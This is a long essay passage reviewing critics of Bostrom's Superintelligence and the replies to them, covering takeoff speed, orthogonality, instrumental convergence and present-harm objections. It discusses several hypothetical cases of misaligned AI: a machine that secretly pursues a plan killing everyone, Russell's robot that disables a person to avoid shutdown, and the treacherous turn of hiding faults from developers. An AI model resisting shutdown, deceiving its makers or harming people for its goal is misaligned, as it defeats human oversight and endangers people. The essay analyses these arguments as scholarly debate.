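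Marcus and Davis also thought AI lacked common sense, and they proposed a way to provide it. They called deep learning "a kind of idiot savant" (quoted in a review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology) because it perceives brilliantly but comprehends very little. They thought computers can't really read because they don't know how the world works. According to getAbstract's summary, they considered older AI, which manipulates symbols according to rules, good at working out how the parts of a sentence fit together but terrible at learning, and thought deep learning had the opposite strengths. They therefore wanted AI programs to have a large body of general knowledge in symbolic form. Kyunghyun Cho, a deep learning researcher who knows both men, was underwhelmed. In *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, he writes that a colleague's work on learning common sense from language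 had done more than the book to convince him that common sense matters. Developers later went much further with learning from language than with the symbolic approach Marcus and Davis proposed.

Shane thinks the danger of AI lies in its stupidity. She attributes a 2016 crash partly to Tesla having trained its Autopilot for highways, so that it failed to recognise a truck from the side on a city street. One of her rules is that an AI takes the path of least resistance to its programmed goal. She imagines a simulated AI that has to keep people out of a dangerous hallway during a fire and finds that the surest method is to kill everyone. This is a comic example of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. Stupidity doesn't fully explain it, because the program achieves its stated goal perfectly, and a cleverer program would find more solutions of this kind. Shane's examples support the warning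 books more than her reassuring tone suggests.

Pinker was the most sceptical of these authors. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his book, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to its own kind of problem. He calls AGI a barely coherent concept and says that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build it. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, so a faster computer would not become omniscient by reading the internet. In his 2019 essay for *Possible Minds*, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that AI systems at the time worked only on problems that required no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning.

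### Would a clever machine want the wrong thing?

Pinker thinks that intelligence and the desire to dominate occur together in humans only because natural selection is competitive. In his view, a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures who cook themselves for people to eat. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since Pinker's statement that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is close to the orthogonality thesis. They disagree about instrumental convergence, which the extract from Pinker's chapter does not address.

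Pinker calls stories about an AI granting wishes that go wrong self-refuting. He argues that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what a simple request means. He considers the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions part of intelligence.

Mitchell (2019) makes a fuller version of this argument against Russell in a New York Times essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. Mitchell replies that human intelligence is an integrated whole, in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She argues that any generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives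 along with its other qualities as it took part in human society. Common sense, values and social judgement would restrain it, in her view, because general intelligence can't exist without them.

Mitchell also doubts that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. Her mentor, Douglas Hofstadter, once asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't use the rapid calculations of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a machine's conscious thinking might likewise have no access to the calculations in its circuits. This is a good reason not to assume the combination is possible, but a thinking computer could still use a calculator, as people do, and at electronic speed. Mitchell wrote that she could not prove her view of intelligence.

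The usual reply is that a machine can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it. A fraudster, for example, may understand exactly what his victim wants. Suppose the climate machine ranks its plans only by how soon carbon dioxide falls to the target. One plan takes fifty years and harms nobody, while another takes ten and kills everyone. A machine with excellent common sense would know that the second plan would horrify its makers. It would still rank that plan first, because their horror doesn't affect the ranking, and it could use its understanding to keep the plan secret. Pinker's first argument leads to the same conclusion. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, greater intelligence can't by itself give a machine the goal of doing what people meant.

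Mitchell's position withstands this reply only if general intelligence brings values as well as understanding. That is a substantial claim, and her only example is humans. When she repeated her objection in a debate on AI risk, she called the idea of a superhuman machine without common sense the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* treats this as a crux of the disagreement about the risk. In 2022 she also described Bostrom's superintelligence as a machine without any goals or values of its own, in a passage that *What does it mean to align AI with human values?* quotes and criticises. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, a superintelligence could have almost any goals.

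The reply has a weakness too, because it is based on the assumption that programmers fix a machine's goal in code before the machine understands anything. Developers of large language models work in the opposite order, so when they train a model to follow instructions, they can draw on what it has already learned about human intentions. Such a model usually interprets ordinary requests sensibly, and on this point Pinker and Mitchell were closer to the truth than the stories about literal-minded genies. As Ord observed in 2024, there is still the problem of making human values guide what such a model does.

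Marcus and Davis avoid some of this difficulty because they don't rely on common sense alone. According to a book review on the software site InfoQ, they think safe AI also requires good engineering, human values and regulation. They add that the greatest danger is that AI's potential for good will go unrealised.

### Tests, factories and false alarms

Pinker also gives reasons for calm that do not depend on what a machine would want. He expects engineers to test AI before they use it, as they do with other technology, and notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. He says governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics. That method works when a society can survive its accidents and learn from them, which Bostrom and Tegmark doubt would be possible with superintelligence.

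Pinker also borrows an argument from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI that designed a better chip would still have to manufacture it, and chip factories need energy, imported materials and tightly controlled buildings. This is a strong objection to a takeoff that lasts hours and depends on new hardware, but a weaker one to improvements in software, which can run on existing chips. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof computer is "Don't build one." That is easy to follow only if every company and government agrees on which machines fit the description.

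In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived. The world spent about $100 billion on preparations, yet many countries and small businesses that did nothing had no trouble. They serve as a comparison group, which makes his case about Y2K convincing. There is no such group for superintelligence, and the false alarm over Y2K is weak evidence that the fear of AI is also unfounded.

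In *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of misquoting sources and ignoring contrary evidence in the chapter. For example, Pinker quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker used the remark to suggest that AI is like any other technology, but Russell thinks AI researchers have yet to make safety part of their ordinary work. After Torres attacked the book again in Salon, Pinker replied by email that the article offered only appeals to authority. Why Evolution Is True published his reply in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

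### The capability claims against the record

Pinker's claims about capability have held up worst. DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build AGI when he wrote that he knew of no such project. He also wrote that people were not ready to let self-driving cars loose on city streets. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Pinker's statement about stepwise reasoning has held up no better. *The illusion of thinking* (Banks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 per cent on that year's USA Math Olympiad.

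Marcus and Davis were right that scaling up the systems of 2019 would not be enough, since developers also added much further training and connected models to other software. But nobody had to write down a large body of symbolic knowledge first. Deep learning on text produced systems that summarise books and answer questions about them, which is most of what Marcus and Davis thought computers could not do.

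Mitchell's claim is harder to score because it concerns general intelligence, which she expected to take "many decades, if not centuries". The ARC tests come close to measuring what she thought was missing. In a typical puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on which ordinary people average 60 per cent (*OpenAI’s o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

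Scores on the third version rose in the same way, but faster. Banks reports that in April 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 per cent, although people could solve every puzzle. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. This rise refuted, within months, the idea that machines had a fixed ceiling on such puzzles. Yet leading models started near zero on each new version despite their success elsewhere, and changing the setup still made a difference of 30 points, whereas people need no special setup. The scores support the more modest claim that a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another.

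### What the authors think now

Mitchell now defends roughly that modest claim. In an interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said the speed of progress had surprised her and that she was not an "AI hater". She still doubted that language models had the kind of internal model of the world that people use to deal with novelty, and she objected to calling AI systems devious or scheming.

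In her essay for The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Mitchell acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. "Jagged" means that a system may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks similar to people. For example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count, but such details made several models do much worse. Mitchell also describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones were more likely to contain a ruler.

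Some of her evidence comes from systems that developers have since replaced, so it can't show how jagged the models of late 2026 are, but newer evidence points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Two of the models were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on this work. Waymo has a good safety record, but several of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway, and California then barred its cars from freeways.

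Mitchell recommends in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, with careful controls for right answers reached in the wrong way. She is sympathetic to scholars who regard AI as a "normal technology", like printing or bureaucracy, whose effects arrive gradually. On that view, regulators might treat AI like medical devices and worry less about agents that go rogue. But how governments should classify AI depends partly on what it does, and developers now sell systems that act on their own for long periods.

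Pinker has changed his mind less. Marriott (2025), in *I’m pinned between cancel culture and Trump*, reports that Pinker considers a tendency to invent facts "built into the architecture" of language models, calls much of their output third-rate, and doubts the wilder predictions about office work. His complaint about invented facts is still reasonable, but his low opinion of the models' output is hard to reconcile with the mathematics results of the following year.

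Because AI abilities are uneven, a machine may never become better than people at everything at once, which weakens one of the warning books' assumptions. A system that excelled at hacking and persuasion but had poor judgement could still do great harm, and Bostrom lists only six dangerous abilities. Mitchell's findings also count against Pinker's confidence in testing, because a system with uneven abilities can pass every test its makers devise and then fail on a case that looks much the same to them.

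## Reviews that dispute the argument, and the replies

Pinker and Mitchell wrote for general readers, but specialists had been disputing *Superintelligence* in more detail since autumn 2014. They disagreed about which step in its argument was wrong.

### Can a machine want anything?

In October 2014, The New York Review of Books published a review by John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher best known for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. His replies look fluent to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position.

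Searle's review argues that computers compute only because people interpret what they do as computation. In his view, a person who adds 2 and 2 is doing addition whether or not anyone else is watching, but a pocket calculator's electrical states count as addition only because people read them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (a 2017 blog post) quotes his comparison with the heart. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, and Searle thought a computer model of a brain would likewise produce no consciousness. He concluded that a superintelligence could not decide to destroy people, because real malice requires a conscious mind.

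Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice. He told the interviewer for *Architects of Intelligence* that the worry is a machine "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want". In a footnote in *Superintelligence*, he names Searle, disagrees with him about whether machines could have "true intentionality", and calls the question irrelevant to the book. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) points out that Searle never mentions this passage. It also responds to Searle's claim that Deep Blue did not literally play chess. Someone trapped on a giant board with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care how good its moves were, not whether it counted as a chess player. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software that had no motives.

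Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, makes the same reply, that the danger lies in what the machine does. Searle had conceded that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess. Bostrom's argument depends only on behaviour, so the objection fails even if Searle was right about minds.

*'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a 2024 retrospective in Quillette, accepts that a machine without feelings could in theory wipe out humanity. But it doubts that such a machine could value novelty or make real discoveries, because people evaluate ideas partly by how they feel about them. This claim about ability can be tested, and AI systems have since helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems, though nobody has established that they feel anything. The retrospective also argues that programmers have to put goals into code, and that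 code contains nothing equivalent to desire. Yet it describes language models as following "inscrutable rules extracted from large training datasets", and we can't be sure which goals those rules serve if nobody wrote them.

### Can intelligence keep rising?

Ernest Davis, who later wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, thought Bostrom's opening chapters were the best survey of their subject he had seen, but he disputed the argument that follows. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Davis objected that Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff treats intelligence as a single number that can keep rising. Memory and processing speed can be expressed as numbers, he argued, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. A machine that runs at a tenth of another's speed can still do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long. Davis also argued that more intelligence does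 not always bring more power. Brain size grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, and that earlier growth gave no animal control of the planet. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

In its reply to Davis, MIRI says the argument doesn't need to measure intelligence as a single number, and quotes a note in which Bostrom suggests representing ability as a surface in many dimensions instead. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated the argument without such a number. He argued that if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities will improve too if they correlate with programming ability.

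That repair works, but it adds a premise about how closely the abilities are linked. Suppose a system's programming ability doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level. If its skill at persuasion grows as the square root of its programming ability, it becomes 32 times as persuasive, but if that skill grows only as the tenth root, it becomes just twice as persuasive. MIRI lists as an open question whether the abilities that matter most would lag far behind the one that grows explosively.

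MIRI responds to the point about speed by arguing that a fast mind is dangerous precisely because it saves time. It imagines someone who travels back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology and might then dominate the world. But the traveller arrives with the technology already built, while a fast mind would have to build its own.

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who reviewed the book in 2016, gave a reason to expect a limit to what AI can do. Good decisions depend on predictions, and in complicated systems small errors grow. For example, if a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, it is useful for about ten days. A machine that measured everything a thousand times more precisely would get only about ten more days. Lawrence compared AI with machine tools. Engineers used each generation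 of tools to make a more precise one, until they approached physical limits.

Bostrom also accepts that there are limits, and Lawrence thinks they are probably well above human level. Lawrence rejects the idea of a machine with unlimited foresight. His objection matters less in a contest, where a machine that can see twenty days ahead would still have a large advantage over people who can see ten. He and Davis seriously weaken the claim about speed, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a machine far better than people at a few dangerous skills would be hard to control.

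### Could one project outrun everyone else?

Three years before he complained about the sudden leap in Tegmark's story, Hanson made the same objection to *Superintelligence*. He could not see how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined, when intelligence has so many separate parts to improve. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make the whole city bow down. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds his later evidence that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. Bostrom could still be right if AI is one of the bigger ones, but he would need to explain why it would be.

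In 2018 Paul Christiano, who had led the work on backflips, made a different case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build and often nearly as useful, so weaker AI should transform the world before anyone builds the kind Bostrom describes. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19 per cent a year.

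A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the test to a case where AI can replace human labour. Suppose human output is 1 and AI's output triples every year. The total first doubles within one year when AI's output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, and ordinary human growth makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 0.5 to 2. The total rose by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The commenter, apparently Christiano himself, raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

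Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but very different achievements. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas engineers will try to make each generation of AI as useful as they can. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano's later dispute with Yudkowsky as a successor to the one Hanson began in 2008.

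A gradual takeoff could still leave people very little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Rivals might keep up with each other over such a period, making it harder for one of them to seize control, but legislatures might not be able to respond in time.

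### Do ideas get harder to find?

David Thorstad (2024), the critic of Ord's estimates, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom and other defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given enough support for their growth assumptions. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. By a well-known estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

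Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, showed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a machine could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. In his example, each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first adds half the starting level, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the machine never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was. Roman Yampolskiy, replying in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), agrees that the easy discoveries come first. How reassuring such a limit is depends on the machine's starting level, since a machine with twice the ability of the best human researchers would still be very capable.

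Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what the dispute turns on, using a model that economists developed for research in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, progress is slower than exponential.

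If AI does the research and *A* is how efficiently it uses its computers, then with a fixed stock of computers, the amount of research labour is proportional to *A*. The total exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.2, and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. A β of 0.9 gives an exponent of 0.8, and there is no explosion.

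Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion, β would have to be at least as large as λ. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, partly with empirical arguments, which are the right kind of evidence for determining β and λ.

Ord raises a difficulty that most of these models leave out. Every round of improvement takes time, and a machine's ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round doubles the machine's ability, the first takes a year, and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The machine would become infinitely capable after two years. If no round can take less than three months, it would complete only four rounds in those two years and be 16 times as capable as at the start. It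 would then keep improving sixteenfold every year without ever becoming infinitely capable. Ord also identifies a neglected middle case, in which growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

Sceptics have also asked for an example of AI that keeps improving itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that no system had done so without human help, and that gains in experiments were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two. This fairly describes a process that still depended on people, but it can't show what would happen once AI did most of the research. Ord reports that AI systems already write code for their successors and run experiments to improve them.

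Bostrom's scenario of one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world within days now looks weak, because it requires both very rapid rounds of improvement and rivals who are far behind. An intelligence explosion that takes a year or more, among several competing companies, is much harder to dismiss. Ord notes that even then, faster progress would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

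### From possible goals to likely ones

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI, expected it within one or two decades, and thought superintelligence would follow within years, but he disputed Bostrom's account of what such a machine would want. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel points out that the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and goals could "in principle" combine in almost any way. In principle, he writes, thermodynamics also allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. The instrumental convergence thesis has a similar gap, since Bostrom applies it to a "wide range" of goals without saying whether that means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent.

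Goertzel's main point is that engineers will build, teach and use a mind rather than pick one at random, and that its later development will start from there. This is a good answer to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible hostile minds. Bostrom must then rely on his conjecture that simple goals are easier to build in than human ones, and his argument depends more on that conjecture than on either thesis.

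Goertzel is less convincing when he doubts that advanced machines would protect themselves or their goals. He suggests that in a struggle between AI systems, those that created more powerful successors quite unlike themselves would win. He may be right, but machines selected for winning such struggles would be no safer for people.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine would need general intelligence to take over the world, and that in people this includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If each premise needs a different meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow. Olle Häggström, who wrote *Here Be Dragons*, replied that a machine could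 be able to reflect on its goals without being moved to change them. His reply seems right, since a general planning a war can read moral philosophy and still want to win. But Müller and Cannon do show that defenders have to argue for this and can't get it from a definition.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and asked which actions would then tend to be rational. He found tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve existing desires, and to keep more choices open. As an example of the last, if one path leads to three of four possible outcomes and another leads to the fourth, an agent whose favourite outcome was chosen at random has a 75 per cent chance of preferring the first path. Gallow found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list,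 such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support a forecast of catastrophe only weakly. His result is evidence against a general law, but it is less informative about any particular machine because real developers don't choose goals at random.

The best-known public exchange on the subject took place on Facebook in 2019 and included Yann LeCun, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had written an article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a toy example in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. He argued that the robot would press the button even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

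If the robot scores 1 point for the coffee and has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off first, pressing the button to prevent that raises its expected score from 0.99 to 1. LeCun said that only a very foolish engineer would leave out a safeguard, and here a penalty of 0.02 for disabling people would be enough. But the engineer has to think of that penalty in advance, and do the same for every other harm. LeCun expected engineers to add new safeguards as problems came up, which works as long as the machine doesn't prevent them. Russell's off-switch game was meant to answer whether it would.

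Davis had proposed in 2014 that the machine be told to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people so that the machine couldn't manipulate their opinions. He thought understanding human morality would be one of AI's easier problems, and the performance of language models largely supports him. MIRI gave the same reply that others gave Mitchell, that understanding is not the same as motivation, and added that progress in ethics is harder to check than progress in, say, computer vision. Davis also wanted every robot to contain a hidden device that would cut its power, or set off a small grenade, on command. This is a reasonable precaution for a robot, but it wouldn't stop software that has copied itself to other computers.

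### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for his work on nanotechnology, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people might get everything they want from superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. An engineer designing a bridge might use one service to propose plans, a second to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs, and then choose a plan. AI research would also become a set of services. Advances in AI could then speed up further advances across the industry, without any machine rewriting its own code or pursuing its own aims over many years.

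Drexler's account of AI as a set of services challenges an assumption common to the earlier books, that the most capable system will be a single agent with a lasting goal. He didn't think his version was safe in every respect, because people could still use powerful services to do harm.

The main difficulty with Drexler's argument is that he showed a single agent is a choice without showing that people would stop at services. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that customers would prefer agents because they get more done when a person doesn't have to approve every step. The agents now on sale suggest that Branwen was right. Still, a company may run thousands of copies of one model on separate, limited jobs, which looks more like Drexler's picture than like the sole ruler Bostrom described.

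### Suspicion of the argument itself

Some critics distrust the whole style of reasoning. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski mocked the idea that intelligence brings power. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a war against emus in 1932, and that the most intelligent person he had ever met was a former roommate who did nothing but lie around. These examples count against the view that intelligence always wins, but European settlers in Tasmania exterminated the local emu without setting out to.

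He also took what he called an outside view, arguing that if people in robes and beads come to your door with an excellent argument about an approaching UFO, you may be right to send them away even if you can't find the mistake. This is a sensible way to decide whether an argument deserves your time, but it depends on who is making the argument, so it became less persuasive once researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton began to voice the same fear. It also doesn't identify an error in any premise.

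Goertzel complains that Bostrom hedges each sentence so carefully that nobody could prove it wrong, while the book as a whole leaves an impression of near-certain disaster. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel thinks its answer is really "maybe". There is no chapter on whether the default is utopia. The complaint is fair, and it explains why readers disagree about what Bostrom claims. Criticism of this type has continued. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists recent papers on how charismatic stories of extinction distort attention.

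Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, re-examined the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He found that they relied on abstract thought experiments and on a machine that becomes very capable quite suddenly. He argued that, in practice, developers improve a system's abilities and its behaviour together. For example, nobody would call a cleaning robot capable if it wrecked the furniture. Most possible machines may be dangerous, just as most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's parts would crash, but this is weak evidence about the ones people build after years of trial and error.

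The reply to Garfinkel's objection is the "treacherous turn". Trial and error removes only the faults that developers can see, and a sufficiently capable machine might hide its own. The objection is strongest if progress is gradual, because the first machines to attempt deception would probably do it badly and get caught. Garfinkel did not conclude that the risk was negligible, and he still wanted more people to work on it.

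### Which version the reviewers answered

Brundage complained in 2015 that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common. Searle's review is the clearest case. It attributes to Bostrom a fear of malicious machines and a warning of an "impending apocalypse", with computers as intelligent as people arriving "soon", although Bostrom thought the experts in his survey gave too little weight to late dates. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, also answered a fear of machines that are "intentionally evil to us". He said that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, but also told everyone to relax because it was so far off. Wilks argued that science fiction had helped to motivate the revival of the idea, which could be true without making the idea false. The Quillette review is a close reading of the book, but it misreads the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a machine's goals conflict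 with human ones, when the thesis is only that they are independent of its intelligence.

Defenders of the book disagree about whether Davis misrepresented it. MIRI objects that Bostrom never claimed a machine could be omnipotent or infinitely intelligent, but *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* finds no significant misrepresentation. Lawrence, Hanson, Goertzel, Drexler and Garfinkel all responded to what Bostrom wrote. Several knew him or his colleagues well. Hanson had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and Goertzel had organised a conference with Bostrom, so ignorance of the argument can't explain their dissent. People on both sides also had a stake in the dispute. Goertzel ran an AI company, and MIRI, which wrote many of the replies, existed to promote concern about AI risk.

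The critics disagreed with one another, so the number of hostile reviews is a poor measure of the argument's strength. Goertzel expected AGI soon and a fast takeoff, while Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Searle denied that machines have goals at all. If three reviewers each reject a different one of an argument's three premises and accept the other two, all three reject the argument, yet each premise has the support of two of them. The argument would look hopeless by a count of reviews but sound by a vote on each premise. If the reviewers had all rejected the same premise for independent reasons, that would be much stronger evidence against the argument. They came closest to this on the speed of the takeoff, which Davis, Hanson, Christiano, Thorstad and Garfinkel all questioned.

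## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

The reviewers of *Superintelligence* disputed whether its argument is sound. Other critics object to the effects of repeating it, and they could be right about those effects even if every premise were true. They say that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms, spreads a contested ideology, lets a narrow group define humanity's interests and helps the companies that build AI.

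Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016), that the warnings of Bostrom and Elon Musk were a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were building into software. The essay appeared the month after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quotes her suggestion that a machine "apex predator" might be the biggest risk for affluent white men, but that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) extends the complaint to labour and surveillance. Its examples include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices choose their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators who view images of child abuse so that AI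 systems can learn to filter them.

Undark accepts that such harms need immediate attention but replies that pointing to them doesn't answer Bostrom's main worry. Human extinction would also kill the people Crawford is concerned about, and their suffering now is no evidence against a worse danger later. Crawford's point is about priorities, and it may explain why comfortable professionals find a remote catastrophe more gripping than software that will never be used to judge them. Good stories may have the same effect. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's "wonderful stories" make the subject easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Christian tried to avoid choosing between present and future harms by treating them as one problem.

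### The charge of ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had criticised Pinker's chapter on existential threats, argue that the values behind the effort to build AGI descend from twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres believe that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its members evade accountability. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, their evidence includes Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks, which listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that intellectually talented people would have too few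 children. Bostrom expected other developments to make this possibility irrelevant first.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything and replies that Torres seems to be objecting to analytic moral philosophy in general, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. That reply is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye. It is a weaker defence of Bostrom's claim that a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh many deaths today, because that claim directly affects how people spend money.

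The history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reasons to acquire computers regardless of its inventor's views on eugenics. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers work not on AGI but on systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Their recommendation resembles Drexler's proposal for AI services and would also reduce the danger Bostrom describes.

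### Who speaks for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge, and both consider the study of global catastrophes vital. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they find in *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *The Precipice*. This approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, and with strong longtermism, which in some situations puts the far future ahead of people alive now.

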